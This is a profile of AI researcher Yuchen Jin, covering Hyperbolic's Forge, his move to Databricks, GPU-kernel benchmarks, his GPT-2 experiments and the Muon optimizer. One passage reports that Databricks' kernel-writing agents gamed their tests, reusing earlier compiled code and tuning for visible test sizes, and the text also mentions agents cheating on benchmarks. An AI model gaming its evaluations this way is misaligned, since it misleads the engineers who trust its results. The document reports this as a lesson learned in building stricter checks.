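Forge, which Hyperbolic announced on June 10, 2026, dealt with reliability more directly. PVP, one of Hyperbolic's investors, wrote in *Hyperbolic Launches Forge, an Infrastructure Layer for Reliable GPU Provisioning* (2026) that Forge sets up and secures each supplier's machine, monitors it while a customer uses it and cleans it before the next customer arrives. Hyperbolic first used Forge for on-demand GPU rental and planned to extend it to inference and cluster management software. The announcement gives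 no failure rates from before or after Forge, so it doesn't show how much reliability improved.

Hyperbolic still relied on other companies' GPUs, but Forge gave it much more control over how those machines ran. Jin's X profile listed Databricks as his employer by June 6, four days before the announcement. He may have worked on Forge before leaving, but there is no public evidence either way.

### The move to Databricks

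Jin's start date at Databricks, his role there and his reason for leaving Hyperbolic do not appear to be public. The August 2026 AI Engineer profile calls him Hyperbolic's CTO only when describing how the company began.

Jin had at least one earlier connection to Databricks. Its co-founder and chief architect, Reynold Xin, became an adviser to Hyperbolic in May 2024 (Hyperbolic, 2024). Xin is known for his work on Apache Spark, an open-source program for processing large amounts of data. The two men may well have met through Hyperbolic, but the connection does not show that Xin had any part in hiring Jin.

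In July 2026, Databricks took the lead on SOL-ExecBench, an Nvidia benchmark for GPU kernels, with code written by AI agents. A kernel is a small program that carries out a single operation on a GPU. Nvidia designed the benchmark to measure how close a kernel comes to the limits of the chip, whereas many benchmarks compare a new kernel with existing software.

One headline credited Jin with the result, but his post on X credited a colleague, apparently Lesheng Jin, and outside partners. The agents worked within Kernel Design Agents, a framework from MIT's HAN Lab. *JustGoal* (2026), a later paper on AI-written kernels, explains that the framework uses Anthropic's Claude Code to write kernels and OpenAI's Codex to decide independently whether to accept them. The framework also gives the agents lessons from production code and tools for finding where a kernel loses time.

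The lead was short-lived. *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) describes another system that took first place on the benchmark's L1 leaderboard on October 27 and held it, apart from a brief loss, into November. By November 11, that system also led the L2 and Quantization leaderboards. Dumoulin found that adding agents could not keep improving the search unless the system also measured their kernels reliably.

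Databricks engineers had reached a similar conclusion in September. Li, Khudia and Lesheng Jin described Proteus, a system in which agents write kernels for the exact sizes of data that a model uses, in *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*. Some of the agents' early kernels looked fast only because of flaws in the test. One reused compiled code from an earlier attempt, and another did well on the visible test sizes but badly on hidden ones. The team had to build stricter checks before it could trust the speedups.

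For Qwen 3.5 122B, an open-weight language model, Li and colleagues reported individual kernels that were 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best available in vLLM. The whole model would speed up by less. If a kernel takes 10% of the running time, making it 5.2 times as fast cuts the total by only about 8%. The one kernel they describe in detail had a speedup of at most 1.6 times over its reference version. The article shows that Databricks was working on efficient GPU code, but Yuchen Jin is not an author, so it doesn't show what he was doing there.

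## How did @Yuchenj_UW become a widely followed account on AI?

By June 2026, @Yuchenj_UW had about 163,700 followers on X, including Andrej Karpathy and John Schulman, two of OpenAI's co-founders. There seem to be no dated counts from earlier years, so the timing of the account's growth is unknown. In 2024, Jin ran a series of experiments in which he trained language models himself, and he posted what he found. These posts are the best-documented early reason to read the account.

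### Training GPT-2 in public

GPT-2 is a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. The smallest has 124 million parameters and the largest, GPT-2 XL, has about 1.5 billion. In 2024 Karpathy was developing llm.c, a program of about 4,000 lines that trains such models from scratch. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a run that trained the smallest model on 10 billion tokens using a server with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs.

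Jin used llm.c for much larger training runs. Hugging Face's *llm.c Exploration* (2024) lists nine of his models, with 124 million to 7.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters multiplied by tokens, so each 1.5-billion-parameter run needed about 126 times as much as the $20 run. On the same server, that would have cost around $2,500 and taken eight days, while the 7.3-billion-parameter run would have cost nearly $12,000 and taken more than five weeks. These are rough estimates, and Jin may well have used faster chips, but few people were running experiments of this size for a post on X.

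He generally changed one thing at a time. He trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on two competing collections of web text, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, and he trained the two smallest models with two different learning-rate schedules. Four of the model pages link to his posts about the results. X addresses encode the time of posting, so it is possible to date them:

| Post on X | Parameters | Training data | Schedule |
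|---|---|---|---|
| July 16, 2024 | 1.5 billion | DCLM-Baseline | Cosine |
| July 20, 2024 | 1.5 billion | FineWeb-Edu | Cosine |
| July 25, 2024 | 350 million | FineWeb-Edu | Warmup-stable-decay |
| July 27, 2024 | 7.3 billion | FineWeb-Edu | Cosine |

The schedule test returned to the problem Jin had worked on in AutoLRS. A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve, so the engineer has to decide at the start how long training will last. The warmup-stable-decay schedule, which he used in Hugging Face's *gpt2 350M 100B FinewebEdu wsd hf*, holds the rate steady for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. Here is how the two compare if the decay takes up the last fifth of training and the cosine curve falls to zero:

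| Share of training completed | Cosine | Warmup-stable-decay |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85% of peak rate | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 15% | 100% |
| 90% | 2% | 50% |

With the second schedule, an engineer who wants to train for longer can resume from a copy of the model saved during the steady phase, whereas with cosine the learning rate is already very low by then.

The model pages, such as Hugging Face's *gpt2 1558M 100B FinewebEdu hf*, describe little more than the set-up and refer readers to X for "detailed info and observations". Few people seem to have wanted the models. In one monthly count, none of the nine had more than 18 downloads, and Jin's Hugging Face account had only 22 followers. His audience was on X, where he explained what he had learned.

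### Muon

Jin's next experiments stayed relevant for much longer. In late 2024 he worked with the researcher Keller Jordan on an optimizer called Muon. An optimizer is the part of a training program that determines how to change a model's parameters after each batch of examples. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) lists Jin second among its seven authors.

Muon keeps the basic training rule but replaces the gradient with a processed version of M, a running total of recent gradients in which older ones gradually fade:

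new parameters = old parameters − η × Ortho(M)

M is a matrix, a grid of numbers that describes a change to one layer of the network. Any matrix breaks down into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Jordan noticed that a few directions were far stronger than the rest in the updates from ordinary optimizers. The Ortho step makes all the strengths roughly equal. He speculated that this helps because some weak directions are still important for learning.

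Calculating the singular values exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales the matrix down and then applies a short formula to it five times. The effect on each strength x is:

φ(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Suppose one direction starts with a strength of 0.80 and another with 0.05:

| Rounds completed | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
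| 2 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 0.76 |

The first direction begins 16 times as strong as the second and ends about 1.5 times as strong. The values never settle at exactly 1, but Jordan found that anything between about 0.7 and 1.3 worked just as well. The formula uses only matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very quickly, and it works with low-precision arithmetic. In the small model Jordan used for most of his tests, it added about 0.7% to the total computation.

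Muon trains only the matrices in a network's hidden layers. A standard optimizer, AdamW, trains the input and output layers and any parameters that are not matrices.

### What did Jin contribute?

Jordan designed Muon and credited Jin with the experiments showing that it still worked on larger models and longer runs. Jin also supplied most of the project's computing time on Nvidia H100s.

The main result at larger scale was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that matched GPT-2 XL on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage. Training it on eight H100s took 10 hours with Muon, compared with 13.3 hours with AdamW. Jordan and colleagues put the cost of the Muon run at $175, or about $2.19 per GPU-hour, and at that price the AdamW run would have cost about $233. The write-up doesn't list who ran each test, but Jin very probably ran this one, because it closely matches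 the work he is credited with.

Jordan was scathing about research on optimizers. He argued that many optimizers appear to beat AdamW in papers only because AdamW was poorly tuned, and that new methods should be tested in open competition. His main evidence for Muon was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed score as fast as possible. Using Muon made the record run 1.35 times as fast in October 2024. Seven different researchers set the next 12 records, all with Muon, though any of them could have switched back if a better-tuned AdamW had been faster.

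Jin's larger run lacked that protection, because the same team tuned both optimizers. It was also well below commercial scale. Jordan listed training with more than 20 billion parameters and a trillion tokens as an open question.

Muon has since passed that test. The developer varunneal reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 used it, and DeepSeek-V4 uses a version with ten rounds of the formula instead of five. Muon has also helped make small models cheaper to train. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy reported passing GPT-2's performance in about three hours for $73, and credited Muon, along with better chips, software and data.

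Jin paid for much of the early work on Muon, though he did not invent it, and helped show that it was worth trying on bigger models. This is his clearest contribution to AI research after Relax.

### How newsletters spread his posts

Two months after the GPT-2 posts, Jin was appearing in AI newsletters. AI News, a Smol AI newsletter that summarizes discussion on X and elsewhere, has tagged his handle in at least eight issues. Judging by the events they cover, these issues appeared between September 2024 and May 2025, six of them from late February 2025 onward.

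Most of these issues are about new models. One from April 2025 covers the troubled release of Llama 4, when Meta had to deny training the model on test questions. Jin was one of only four people tagged in that issue, and two of the others, Ahmad Al-Dahle and Yann LeCun, were senior figures at Meta. Other issues with Jin's tag cover OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude 4 and a new version of DeepSeek's R1. The tags suggest that the newsletter's editors were reading him, but they are weaker evidence that his opinions shaped the coverage, because the summaries do not quote him by name.

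News sites also picked up his posts, sometimes carelessly, as with the July 2026 headline about Databricks' benchmark result.

### What does he post about?

By 2026, coding tools had become his main subject. An automated classification of 199 posts from the middle of the year gave these shares:

| Topic | Share |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | 32.1% |
| AI agents | 21.1% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 15.7% |
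| Open-source models | 9.9% |

Most of these percentages do not correspond to a whole number of posts out of 199 (15.7% would be 31.2 posts), so they may be shares of topic mentions or use some other weighting. The categories also overlap, since Claude Code and Codex are agents. Posts from a few weeks in 2026 are also weak evidence of what attracted readers in 2024, before either product existed.

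Classifying Jin's posts by topic also leaves out their tone. He mixes technical comments, jokes about working in AI, and news and rumors from inside the labs.

His June 2025 post about OpenAI's coming open-weight model shows why the rumors are hard to assess. OpenAI released such a model, gpt-oss, that August. But the company had announced its plans in March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June that the model would arrive later in the summer. So the post is evidence of inside knowledge only if it was right about something OpenAI had not yet made public, such as the exact release date or how the model would compare with its rivals.

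### AI risk and governance

Jin has said little publicly about AI risk. In July 2026 he commented on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, and on agents that cheat on benchmarks. Such cheating occurs close to his own field, and his colleagues at Databricks ran into it with AI-written GPU code. He does not seem to have published a longer argument about how dangerous advanced AI is or what governments should do about it.

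He has said more about who should have access to AI. In a May 2024 profile, he told Hyperbolic that he wanted to give developers and researchers tools to advance AI safely and openly. In the original version of his December 2024 company post, he also called for collective governance of AI. He doesn't explain in either text what safety would require, or what should happen if releasing a powerful model freely turned out to be dangerous.

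### Did he have a commercial interest?

Hyperbolic made money by running open-weight models and renting out GPUs, so Jin stood to gain when people were excited about either. When DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025, Hyperbolic offered access to it the same day and advertised its improved scores, including a rise from 70% to 87.5% on AIME, a mathematics contest. Smol AI included Jin's handle in the tags for its coverage of the release. A January 2025 issue of AI News that tagged him also mentioned Hyperbolic's GPU rentals.

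However, he writes a great deal about products that Hyperbolic did not sell. In the 2026 sample, Claude Code and Codex together made up 47.8% of the total, almost five times the share for open-source models. He has often praised closed products, which is hard to explain if he was simply promoting what his company sold.

The sample is weak evidence about his time at Hyperbolic, though, because he had probably already moved to Databricks. Databricks sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as well as open-weight ones, so he may have had a commercial reason to speak well of both kinds.

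His interest matters most when readers can't check his claims. For example, he didn't give enough detail for anyone to repeat his comparison of Hyperbolic's software with vLLM on an AMD chip. The GPT-2 and Muon experiments are easier to trust because Jin published the GPT-2 models and Jordan released Muon's code. Other researchers later used that code, including some with no connection to Hyperbolic.
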